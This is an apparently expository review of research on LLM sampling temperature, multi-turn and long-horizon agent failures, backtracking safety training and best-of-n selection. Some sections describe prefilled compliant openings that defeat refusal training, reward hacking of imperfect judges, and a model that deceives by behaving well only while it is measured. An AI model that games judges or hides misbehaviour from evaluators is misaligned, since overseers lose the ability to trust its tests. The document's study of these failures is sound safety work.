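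*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can act randomly when they should. In one test, a model guards four servers and can inspect one at a time. An attacker who has watched its past choices attacks the server it inspects least. The best defense is to inspect each server a quarter of the time, which limits the attacker to a 75% success rate. The researchers instructed the model to choose each server with equal probability and made 1,024 separate calls.

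Three Gemini models chose which server to inspect so unevenly that the attacker would succeed 96.6% of the time against one model and 99.9% against the other two. Those two each inspected one of the servers only about once in a thousand calls. The models could work out that an even split was best, but they didn't choose that way.

In other tests, Gu and colleagues asked models for random numbers and varied the decoding settings. The results stayed far from the requested distribution at temperatures from 0 to 2 and across a wide range of top-p and top-k values. Raising the temperature as high as 10 didn't fix the problem either, and it produced many answers in the wrong format. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant may be part of the cause. When asked for a random digit without reasoning first, Qwen3-8B put 66% of its probability on one digit and 31% on another, while its raw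 version gave no digit more than 14%.

When a model reasons before it acts, the reasoning may already have determined the action by the time the decoder samples the tokens that name it. Randomness at that last step then has little effect on what the model does. Randomness earlier in the reasoning can still change the action, but the operator cannot control how often this happens or which alternatives come up.

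*Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (Qiu, Mower and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in agents built on diffusion language models, which fill in many masked words at once instead of writing from left to right. Right after an action failed, repeated samples included sensible alternatives, but most of the probability stayed on the failed action. The researchers then drew 20 candidates at each step and favored those that made the task description most probable. In a household simulation at T = 0.9, this raised one model's success rate from 8.7% to 16.2%. So sampling supplied useful options, but the agent needed a better way to choose among them.

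Randomness can also enter through an agent's observations. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), Zenkri and Brock had GPT-4o solve a simulated mechanical puzzle and sometimes told it the opposite of what its last action had done. The model solved 23% of trials when all the reports were accurate and nearly three times as many when 40% were false, and with the false reports it repeated sequences of actions less often. Few operators would want to give false reports to an agent that handles payments, but the experiment shows how rigidly the model behaved when the reports were accurate.

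An operator who needs truly random actions can draw the random number outside the model. Gu and colleagues found that sufficiently large models could accurately convert a random number in the prompt into a choice with the requested probabilities. Ordinary code can also do this conversion, and can restrict the choice to actions that are safe to try.

### Recovery after a harmful opening

Leaving a loop is usually an improvement, whatever the model does next. One exception is an agent that keeps retrying a deletion it has no permission to make, since it would do more damage if it found a way around the restriction. But when a model is in a harmful state, most of the other actions it could take may be harmful too, so it needs to move toward something specific, such as refusing or asking for confirmation.

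A few words can be enough to put a model in such a state. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on a mixture of general and safety data. The Llama version gave unsafe answers to 5.2% of harmful requests. When the researchers wrote the start of the answer for it, agreeing to help, that rose to 85.0%. Training had taught the model to start with a refusal, but had done much less to teach it to stop once it had started to comply.

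Zhang and colleagues did not vary temperature after these openings. In the closest test, *Strong but Brittle* (2025) steered reasoning models into harmful answers and found that temperatures from 0 to 1.6 changed the harm only marginally. As in the refusal example, an option with a 99% probability at T = 1 still has a probability of about 95% at T = 1.6.

For ordinary harmful requests, with no words supplied, sampling caused more harmful answers than it prevented in Zhang and colleagues' models. Going from greedy decoding to T = 1 raised unsafe answers from 5.2% to 14.4% for Llama and from 10.8% to 25.2% for Gemma. These increases are larger than most in other single-request experiments, perhaps because the models had been trained on fewer than 1,400 safety examples.

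Reasoning models have more opportunity to recover because they can reject a bad idea before they answer. *SafeChain* (2025) found that unsafe reasoning usually led to an unsafe answer, but that models sometimes corrected themselves before answering. In another experiment from the same paper, one 7-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 30% to under 20% as temperature rose to T = 1.2. That score counts a request as safe only if all of several sampled answers are safe, so part of the fall may reflect less consistent answers rather than a higher average rate of harm. Because these were separate experiments, it is unclear whether temperature changed how often the models corrected themselves.

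### Training a model to go back

Zhang and colleagues addressed this by training models to abandon a harmful answer partway through. They added a reset token to the vocabulary. When the model produces it, the software shows the user only what comes after. The earlier text stays in the model's context, where it can help the model write a safer second attempt.

The training has two stages. In the first, the researchers cut off an unsafe answer at a point where a safety classifier already flags it, then train the model to continue with the reset token and a safe answer. In the second, they use pairs of answers to train the model to favor resetting after an unsafe beginning and continuing after a safe one. The second stage was essential, since the Llama model reset in only 0.2% of its answers to the safety prompts after the first stage, compared with 49.9% after the second.

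The table compares these models with ones trained on the same data without the reset token. All figures are shares of harmful requests that led to an unsafe answer:

| Condition | Llama, standard | Llama, backtracking | Gemma, standard | Gemma, backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 5.2% | 1.5% | 10.8% | 6.1% |
| One sample at T = 1 | 14.4% | 2.8% | 25.2% | 7.6% |
| At least one of 10 samples at T = 1 | 66% | 16% | over 80% | 39% |
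| Opening words supplied | 85.0% | 2.6% | 50.4% | 11.6% |

Moving from greedy decoding to T = 1 raised harm by 9.2 percentage points in the standard Llama model and by 1.3 in the backtracking one. In the two-state model, the backtracking training raised b so much that extra entries into the bad state mattered far less. This recovery doesn't depend on sampling randomness, because the reset token is very probable after a harmful opening and greedy decoding can select it too. The backtracking Llama model reset in 98.9% of the cases where the researchers supplied the opening.

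Temperature also made little difference after similar training on reasoning problems. In *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025), a model that had learned to backtrack was about equally accurate across a range of temperatures, and slightly less accurate only at very low ones. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) aims for a more precise correction, in which the model goes back and replaces only the harmful part of its answer.

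Resetting had modest drawbacks in Zhang and colleagues' tests. On the safety prompts, users waited about one second longer for the first visible word, partly because the model sometimes discarded a safe beginning. In ordinary conversations, the model almost never reset.

Backtracking of this kind works on text that nobody has seen or used yet. It can't undo an irreversible action, so an agent's software would have to hold each command until the model had a chance to backtrack. The model also has to recognize that something is wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that unsafe text is often easy to spot once written, while factual and reasoning errors can be harder to spot. An agent that is deleting the wrong database because of a mistaken assumption may not write anything that looks unsafe, so nothing would prompt it to backtrack.

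## Are failures in long runs caused by randomness?

If sampling randomness caused most failures in long runs, greedy decoding would prevent most of them. The most direct evidence comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which studied conversations where a user reveals a task a little at a time. Lowering the temperature made two models much more consistent when they received the whole task at once, but it helped much less or not at all when the same task arrived over several turns.

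### Lowering the temperature in a conversation

Laban and colleagues split ordinary test problems into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will need to reach 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. A second language model plays the user and reveals at most one piece per turn. The conversation ends when the tested model gives a correct answer or the user has nothing left to reveal.

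In the main experiment, 15 models worked on six kinds of task at T = 1, and splitting the tasks across several messages lowered their scores by 39% on average. When the models received the same pieces in a single message, they kept about 95% of their original scores, so the rewording didn't cause the drop.

To measure consistency, the researchers repeated each conversation and defined unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentile scores. A model that scores the same in every run has an unreliability of 0, even if it fails every time. The temperature experiment used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, 40 instructions and 20 runs per condition:

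| How the task arrived | GPT-4o, T = 1 | GPT-4o, T = 0 | GPT-4o-mini, T = 1 | GPT-4o-mini, T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole, in one message | 17.8 | 2.8 | 16.0 | 6.8 |
| As a list of pieces in one message | 20.2 | 5.8 | 20.2 | 9.5 |
| Over several turns, user at T = 1 | 41.0 | 31.8 | 49.8 | 51.0 |
| Over several turns, user at T = 0.5 | 39.5 | 31.8 | 31.7 | 40.5 |
| Over several turns, user at T = 0 | 35.8 | 29.7 | 38.5 | 30.5 |

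The paper says that GPT-4o-mini didn't improve at any user temperature, but that it improved somewhat when the simulated user ran at T = 0.

These tasks are pass-or-fail, so the gap for any one instruction is nearly always close to 0 or 100. The average gap is therefore roughly the share of instructions that had at least 3 successes and at least 3 failures in 20 runs. For GPT-4o, lowering the temperature cut the number of such instructions from about 7 to about 1 out of 40 when the whole task came in one message, but only from about 16 to about 12 when it came over several turns. The drop of four instructions could be due to chance, and so could GPT-4o-mini's mixed results.

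About 30 points of unreliability remained when both the model and the simulated user ran at T = 0. Neither was drawing tokens at random, so the differences between runs presumably began with numerical nondeterminism. When the user ran at T = 1, the model also received differently worded messages in every run, and lowering the model's own temperature couldn't prevent that.

In one sense, then, randomness did cause these differences, because something had to make the runs diverge. But the decoder's random draws were not needed for that. If the arithmetic had been perfectly repeatable, unreliability in the bottom row would have been 0, because all 20 conversations would have been identical. Each instruction would then have either succeeded every time or failed every time, and the average score could have risen or fallen.

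### How an early guess affects later turns

After the first message about the snowball fight, a model can ask for more information or make up the missing numbers and answer. If the two options are about equally likely, one token can determine which it does. A made-up answer stays in the context, and when the real numbers arrive, the model tends to revise that answer instead of starting again. Two runs that differed by one word in the first turn can therefore be solving different problems by the fourth turn.

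In one recorded conversation, a simulated user wanted a total calorie count. Llama-3.1-8B began by describing four pastries unrelated to the task. It kept updating its invented details alongside the real ones, and finally returned only half of the calculation.

The timing of first answers fits this account. On the coding and mathematics tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first offered a complete answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. Some of this gap may exist because certain problems are both harder to solve and more likely to prompt early guesses.

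A test in which the user repeats everything at the end gives more convincing evidence. GPT-4o scored 59.1 when it received the information over several turns, and 76.6 when the user then repeated all of it in a final message. It scored 90.9 when it received the pieces as a list with no earlier conversation. In the last two cases the model had all the information in one message, so the earlier conversation seems to have lowered its score by about 14 points. The same comparison shows a drop of about 18 points for GPT-4o-mini.

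Splitting a task doesn't hurt performance if each part can be done on its own. When the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, neither model translated it worse than when it had the whole document, because new sentences didn't change the translation of earlier ones.

Laban and colleagues attribute most of the performance loss in conversations to unreliability, which more than doubled. Aptitude, their name for the 90th percentile score, fell by only 16%. That split understates how much ability the models lost. On a pass-or-fail task with ten runs per instruction, a model that drops from nine successes to three keeps an aptitude of 100, while its unreliability rises from 10 to 100. Most people would say this model had become worse at the task as well as less predictable.

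### Newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024 and are now far behind the best models. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the main test on recent models and found that the average drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%. These figures are for average scores and don't show whether temperature matters more for these models than it did for GPT-4o.

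*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found an average accuracy loss of 36.3 percentage points across eight models, but GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn coding condition. When users proposed a change and then dropped it, accuracy fell by about 8 points if the exchange took several turns, and by nearly as much if it was all in a single message. Superseded text in the context seems to cause errors even when the final instruction is clear.

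Other work finds that conversations can make models worse without making them less consistent. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied Laban and colleagues' measures to question answering. When models answered from memory, the best scores fell over several turns, but unreliability stayed level. When they could look up documents, the worst runs accounted for most of the loss.

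*Stop Listening to Me!* (2026) tested whether models would keep a correct medical answer while a user suggested a wrong one in each turn. Each suggestion gave the model another chance to switch, and 14 of 17 models ended below their single-message accuracy on one set of exam questions. The pressure to switch comes from the user, though sampling may affect when a model gives way.

Clearing the context appears to help more than lowering the temperature did. *ERGO* (2025) tracks the model's uncertainty about its next token and resets the conversation when that uncertainty suggests a problem. This cut unreliability by 35.3% and raised average aptitude above the level for single messages. Laban and colleagues similarly advise users to ask for a summary of their instructions and take it to a new conversation.

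*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) includes a small temperature comparison for a more recent model, Gemini 3 Flash, on single physics questions about relative motion. Three questions that were hard at T = 0.7 were still hard at T = 1, where the model attempted each question 30 times. These failures look systematic, although the test did not include greedy decoding.

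### Do errors build on one another?

If each step failed independently with probability e, an agent would complete N steps without error with probability (1 − e)^N. If success falls faster than this as tasks get longer, it could mean that one error leads to others. To study this, researchers run each task several times and measure pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts.

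*Beyond pass@1* cites a result from the benchmark τ-bench, in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at retail tasks and in all eight attempts on 25% of tasks. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, only about 2% would have succeeded eight times in a row, so the agent must have been nearly certain to succeed on some of them. We can infer less about the failures, because the two figures are consistent both with no task always failing and with a fifth of tasks always failing. An operator would need to know which is true to decide whether to retry failed tasks.

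*Beyond pass@1* ran ten open models on 396 tasks, three times each, at T = 0.7. On average, the models completed 76% of the tasks that take a person up to five minutes and about 51% of those that take 30 minutes to two hours. The paper concludes that success falls faster than independent errors predict. It assumes that the longer tasks have about four times as many steps, so the prediction for a model is its short-task success rate raised to the fourth power:

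| Model | Short tasks | Long tasks, predicted | Long tasks, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |

The paper's results don't support the conclusion for most models. Only Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air did worse than predicted on long tasks, and GLM's shortfall is well within the margin of error. The other eight models did better than predicted. More models did worse than predicted on medium tasks, but average success was slightly higher on tasks over two hours than on long ones.

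The likely reason is that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many steps an agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. Average partial-credit scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but hardly changed with length on document tasks.

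As further evidence that errors are correlated, the paper reports that 1% of GLM-4.5 Air's runs on the shortest tasks ended before the first subtask was complete, compared with 25% on the longest. The same increase would appear if the first subtask were harder in longer tasks.

The paper also finds that the strongest models' results vary more on long tasks, but it measures variance between tasks, not between runs. Most of the increase follows from lower pass rates. A pass-or-fail result with pass rate p has variance p(1 − p), which grows as p falls from near 100% toward 50%. MiniMax M2.5 passed 93.9% of attempts at the shorter tasks and 83.2% at the longer ones. That drop alone would multiply the variance by 2.4, and the paper reports a factor of 2.6.

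Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, controlled the number of steps directly. In one task, an agent has to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one point at a time, and each point reveals the next. The last column of the table squares the success rate at 8 steps, which is what independent errors would predict at 16:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
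| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

Mittal found that a geometric curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But for the three larger models in this table, success drops much faster between 8 and 16 steps than it would if each step carried a small, independent risk of error. Judging by the percentages, each cell covers only about 15 runs, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 87% to 13%. These models seem to have a run length beyond which they usually fail.

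In the long runs of Mittal's other tasks, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and agents rarely recovered from a first error. Some of this is due to the task design. When a model has to make a series of edits to a short string, one wrong edit makes every later result wrong, even if the model makes the remaining edits perfectly.

Mittal also gave some agents a shortened history. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the full history and about 0.50 with the shortened one. Putting all the steps in a single message didn't slow the decline. It did solve most of the problem in Laban and colleagues' conversations, but those models were failing more from missing information than from the number of operations. Mittal kept the temperature fixed and left its effect for later work, so these results can't show how many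 of the first errors came from sampling.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether errors cause further errors. They gave models the plan and the facts for a long series of simple steps, so the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy per step still fell as the run went on. When the researchers put more errors in the earlier history, the models made more new ones. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it.

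This strengthens the case for a low temperature when the correct token is the most probable one, because preventing the first error also prevents the errors it would have led to. When the first error is itself the most probable choice, as in the refusal example, a low temperature makes that error and the ones that follow more likely.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is consistent and how much varies between runs. They started from a question about future systems: will a failing AI steadily pursue a wrong goal, or will it act in scattered ways that serve no goal? They used a standard formula from statistics:

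error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. In the paper's coding benchmark, each solution has to pass a series of software tests. If a model fails a given test in a fraction f of its runs, its error on that test is f, which is the sum of the squared bias, f², and the variance, f(1 − f). Variance therefore makes up a share 1 − f of the error, which the paper calls "error-incoherence". This share is 90% for a test the model fails in 10% of runs, and zero for a test it always fails, where the error is entirely bias. For multiple-choice questions, the paper uses a version of the formula based on the probabilities of the answers.

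The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science questions, coding problems and questionnaires about topics such as self-preservation. Across these tasks, the share of error due to variance rose with the number of reasoning tokens or actions.

Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. To control for it, the researchers split each question's samples at the median reasoning length. The longer half had a clearly higher variance share and similar accuracy. One critic has suggested that this may still reflect the questions, since a long argument can plausibly lead to more of the possible answers than a short one. Instructing models to reason for longer had a much smaller effect, and slightly lowered the variance share for most of them. Long reasoning may therefore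 be partly a sign that a run has already gone wrong.

### Why variance does not mean greedy decoding would help

The variance in these experiments had sources other than temperature. For the science and general-knowledge questions, the researchers used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and drew three samples with each. Part of the measured variance therefore comes from the models' sensitivity to the examples, which would remain under greedy decoding.

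One of the paper's experiments did use greedy decoding. The researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function, then ran each one from 4,096 starting points. The share of error due to variance rose with the number of steps, and for the larger models variance made up most of the final error. Because greedy decoding involves no sampling, all of this variance came from differences between starting points. A deployed agent also faces a slightly different situation each time, so under greedy decoding its failures can look random even though each one is exactly repeatable.

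Even when sampling causes the variance, greedy decoding can make the result worse. Suppose an agent's first move has four options. One has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to failure, and the other three have 0.2 each and always lead to success. Sampled runs fail 40% of the time, and variance makes up 60% of the error. Halving the temperature raises the failure rate to 57%, and greedy decoding eliminates the variance by making every run fail.

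Combining many runs works better in this example, because most of them succeed. Hägele and colleagues tested this approach by drawing 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaging them in groups of up to 32. Averaging n answers divided the variance by about n and left the bias unchanged. This method, called ensembling, needs the answers to differ, so it uses the randomness that greedy decoding removes. It also needs every attempt to start fresh. The researchers note that this is usually impossible for agents acting in the world, because nobody can reset the world between attempts.

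### The dispute over "incoherence"

The paper and a blog post about it drew criticism soon after they appeared. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected most strongly to the word "incoherence". The paper's definition counts a model as highly incoherent even if its errors are few and tiny, as long as they vary, and counts a broken model as perfectly coherent if it always gives the same wrong answer. RobertM argued that we can therefore infer little from either result about whether an AI could pursue a goal competently. One of the paper's authors replied that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

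RobertM also disputed the claim that larger models are often more incoherent, because the results on model size were mixed, but accepted that the paper could honestly have reported a link between incoherence and task length. Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, apologized for the blog post, which the team had written hastily and has since revised. He defended the paper but agreed that the relationship between incoherence and model size is complex. He called the relationship with task length "extremely robust".

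Sohl-Dickstein and RobertM disagreed most about deliberate deception. Sohl-Dickstein argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would reach the same unwanted outcome repeatedly, so its failures would show up as bias. RobertM worried that such a model would behave well while researchers were measuring it. Its bias would then be missing from the data, and the few remaining errors could be mostly variance. Both points seem right. The method can separate bias from variance in the failures that occur during a test, but it misses any failures that a deceptive model avoids until testing is over.

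*The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* raises the more practical objection that the variance share combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. The greedy experiment supports this objection because sensitivity to the starting point and random sampling both count as variance, but only sampling depends on temperature.

### Failed tasks and harmful actions

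Nearly all of this evidence concerns failed tasks, but an agent can fail without hurting anyone, for example by getting a calorie count wrong, and can break a rule while completing its task. The questionnaires in Hägele and colleagues' experiments are more relevant to safety, and answers to them also varied more when models reasoned for longer. But the questionnaires record what a model says about shutdown or changes to its goals, which may differ from what it does when it has tools.

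Bellibatlu and colleagues compared medical-records agents at two temperatures. Their study comes closer to testing harmful actions, because a wrong order could injure a patient. But they counted failed tasks and differing orders, so the result doesn't show whether dangerous orders became more common.

The effect of temperature hasn't been measured directly, but it probably depends on how the harm arises. Suppose a customer with two old accounts asks an agent to close "the old account." If the agent guesses, the case resembles Laban and colleagues' conversations. A lower temperature would make the agent choose the same account more often, but it would still need to ask the customer which one is right. If the agent knows which account to close but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of typing the other account's number, a lower temperature should prevent most of the errors. Starting a new run can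 rescue a failed conversation, but in either case it doesn't help once the agent has closed the wrong account and the bank can't reopen it.

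## Does best-of-n sampling make behavior safer?

Best-of-n sampling generates n complete outputs and uses a judge to pick the highest-scoring one. If the judge is good at telling safe outputs from harmful ones, this can make behavior safer even when the model's most likely output is harmful.

Selection helps only if the outputs differ. In the refusal example where the harmful option has a 60% probability at T = 1, greedy decoding makes all 16 outputs harmful, so the judge has to pick a harmful one. When sampling at T = 1, all 16 are harmful only 0.03% of the time, and otherwise a judge that always ranks harmful outputs last picks a safe one. At T = 0.5, all 16 are harmful about ten times as often, so a low temperature makes selection less effective here.

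### How far selection can shift the output

The usual measure of how much selection changes a model's behavior is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For best-of-n, the divergence from the model's own distribution is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms, which give a result in units called nats. The derivation has three steps:

1. Arrange all possible outputs on a line from 0 to 1, from the lowest score to the highest, and give each a length equal to its probability. An ordinary sample is then a random point on the line, and every point is equally likely.
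2. Best-of-n draws n points and keeps the rightmost one. All n points fall below v with probability v^n, so the rightmost point has a density of n·v^(n−1), compared with 1 for an ordinary sample.
3. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between these densities, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log v. For the rightmost point, the average of log v is −1/n.

At n = 16 the bound is 1.84 nats, which means the chosen output is, on geometric average, at most about 6.3 times as likely as under ordinary sampling. At n = 1,000 the bound is only 5.9 nats.

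Researchers often treated the formula as exact until *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the formula's value keeps growing with n, but the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, because extra draws make little difference once the better output is almost certain to appear.

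A second bound is more useful for safety. The density n·v^(n−1) never exceeds n, so best-of-n can make any event at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample. For harmful outputs, there is also a simpler argument. The chosen output can be harmful only if at least one of the n outputs is. If each is harmful with probability p, the probability that at least one is harmful is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most np.

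Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs are harmful. With n = 16, a judge that always ranks harmful outputs first raises the rate to 14.9%, just under the limit of 16%. A judge that always ranks them last lowers it to 0.01^16, which is practically zero. Real judges fall somewhere between these extremes:

| How the judge ranks harmful outputs | n = 2 | n = 16 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them first | 2.0% | 14.9% | 63% |
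| One in ten first, the others last | 0.2% | 1.6% | 9.5% |
| One in ten level with safe outputs, the others last | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All of them last | 0.01% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The judge in the second row catches 90% of harmful outputs. With this judge, the harm rate is lowest at n = 2, but from n = 11 on it is higher than the 1% rate without a judge, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one of the rare harmful outputs that the judge scores highest. The judge in the third row misses just as many harmful outputs but doesn't score them above safe ones, so extra samples don't raise the harm rate.

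### Over-optimizing an imperfect judge

The second row shows over-optimization, also called reward hacking, in which stronger selection raises the judge's score while real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of real quality. They trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on that model's preferences, then used those judges to select outputs.

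The true score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain followed

gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the judge. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at d = α/β, which is four times the divergence. If it peaked at n = 16, for example, it would be gone at an n of about 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger judges and judges with more training data allowed larger gains.

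If the judge's score were the true quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise, selection would partly reward luck, but the true quality would still keep rising. It can fall only if the judge's worst errors are concentrated among the highest scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

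If a judge's average squared error is ε² on ordinary outputs, the n-fold bound allows it to be as large as nε² on the chosen outputs. The typical error can therefore grow from ε to ε√n, so quadrupling the number of samples can double it. But too few samples may not include a good output. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, by Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), formalizes this trade-off and proves that in some cases the damage does grow with √n.

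They also tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A small model, Phi-3-Mini, answered each problem up to 8,192 times, and one of four judges chose an answer. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with taking a single answer. The last column is for a more cautious selection rule that Huang and colleagues propose:

| Judge | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Cautious rule |
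|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Replacing the worst judge with the best made far more difference than changing the selection rule. Best-of-n did well with the two better judges, even at this extreme n.

The OASST judge did even worse in *From Curiosity to Caution*, by Yu, Wu and Block (2026), where it selected among answers from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On harder reasoning problems, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues had trained neither the judge nor the model on those harder problems, and an operator whose users send unfamiliar requests may be in a similar position.

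The amount of selection a judge can support also depends on how many human comparisons went into training it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the largest achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further selection has no more information to draw on. Since K is close to log n for large n, this suggests that n can grow roughly in proportion to M. The gains grow slowly, though. In the idealized theory, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by about 40%.

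Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction about M using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained about 95 to 99% of the variation in peak gains. With the smallest judges, a formula using log M instead of its square root fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that peak gains grow slowly with M.

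### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest remedy is to choose the right n. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality under best-of-n either keeps moving in one direction as n grows or reverses exactly once. The theorem also covers judges good enough that quality never falls, although the paper describes reward hacking as inevitable. If quality rises and then falls, an operator has only one peak to find. HedgeTune, the paper's method for finding it, needs true scores for a set of outputs, which might come from people or from a judge too expensive for everyday use.

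Soft best-of-n, which Khalaf and colleagues also test, keeps some randomness in the choice. It applies the softmax formula to the judge's scores and picks an output at random with the resulting probabilities. This adds a second temperature, which controls the choice among outputs instead of the model's choice of tokens. In a simulation where the judge was exactly right except on its top 5% of outputs, where its ranking was reversed, the best setting of this temperature gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50 onward. When a judge's scores were consistently wrong, the best setting ignored them.

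Huang and colleagues' cautious rule works in a similar way. It discards outputs below a threshold score and picks among the rest at random, with probability proportional to how far each score exceeds the threshold. They prove that for a fixed level of caution, performance never falls below a certain floor, however many samples the system draws. A later reply, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), measures success by how often one output beats another instead of by average quality. The earlier remedies are not optimal on that measure, and the paper proposes a variant of best-of-n that provably eliminates reward hacking.

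Yu and colleagues instead penalize unusual outputs, on which a judge is most likely to be wrong. They train a small network to predict the judge's internal activity on typical answers. If the network predicts badly on a new answer, that answer is probably unusual, so the system lowers its score. On GSM8K, this kept accuracy at 81.1% at n = 512, compared with 71.5% for the judge alone. On the harder problems, adding the judge's score to the penalty lowered accuracy from 22.1% to 11.0%.

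This remedy may not carry over to safety. It depends on typical outputs being trustworthy, which is reasonable when harm is rare. If a conversation has made harmful compliance the typical response, the remedy could penalize the refusal instead.

A system can also use several judges, since an output that exploits one judge's mistake may still score poorly with the others. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) combines reward models using adjustable weights, which it calibrates to resist reward hacking. Judges that share training data may also share mistakes, in which case adding more of them would provide little protection.

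### Choosing at random from the top

Taylor (2016) proposed quantilization, a more general method for any agent that would otherwise pick the highest-scoring action. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, explains the idea. The agent starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by expected utility. It then picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution.

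A quantilizer chooses only from the top share q of the original distribution, which makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely. If harm can never be negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the original distribution. This limit is ten times the original expected harm for the top 10% and a hundred times for the top 1%.

This is the n-fold bound with n = 1/q, so a quantilizer is not automatically safer than best-of-n. If 1% of outputs are harmful and the judge ranks them above all the others, a top-10% quantilizer picks a harmful output 10% of the time and best-of-10 does so 9.6% of the time. The quantilizer's advantage is that drawing more samples doesn't make its selection more extreme. If it drew 1,000 outputs and picked one of the top 100 at random, the harm rate would stay near 10%, while best-of-1,000 would choose a harmful output almost every time.

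Taylor showed that no other rule with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility than quantilization. With a 16-fold limit, a quantilizer's average choice scores better than 96.9% of ordinary outputs, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16.

The limit helps only if harmful behavior is rare in the starting distribution. If a model already complies with a harmful request 60% of the time, a limit of ten times that rate gives no protection. Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where an agent chooses many times.

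### Whole runs or single steps

An agent's operator can let the judge choose among 16 complete runs or among 16 candidates for each step. With a perfect judge, choosing at each step works better in long runs. Suppose that each step independently goes wrong 1% of the time:

| Steps in the run | One run is clean | At least one of 16 runs is clean | Clean run with 16 candidates per step |
|---|---|---|---|
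| 10 | 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
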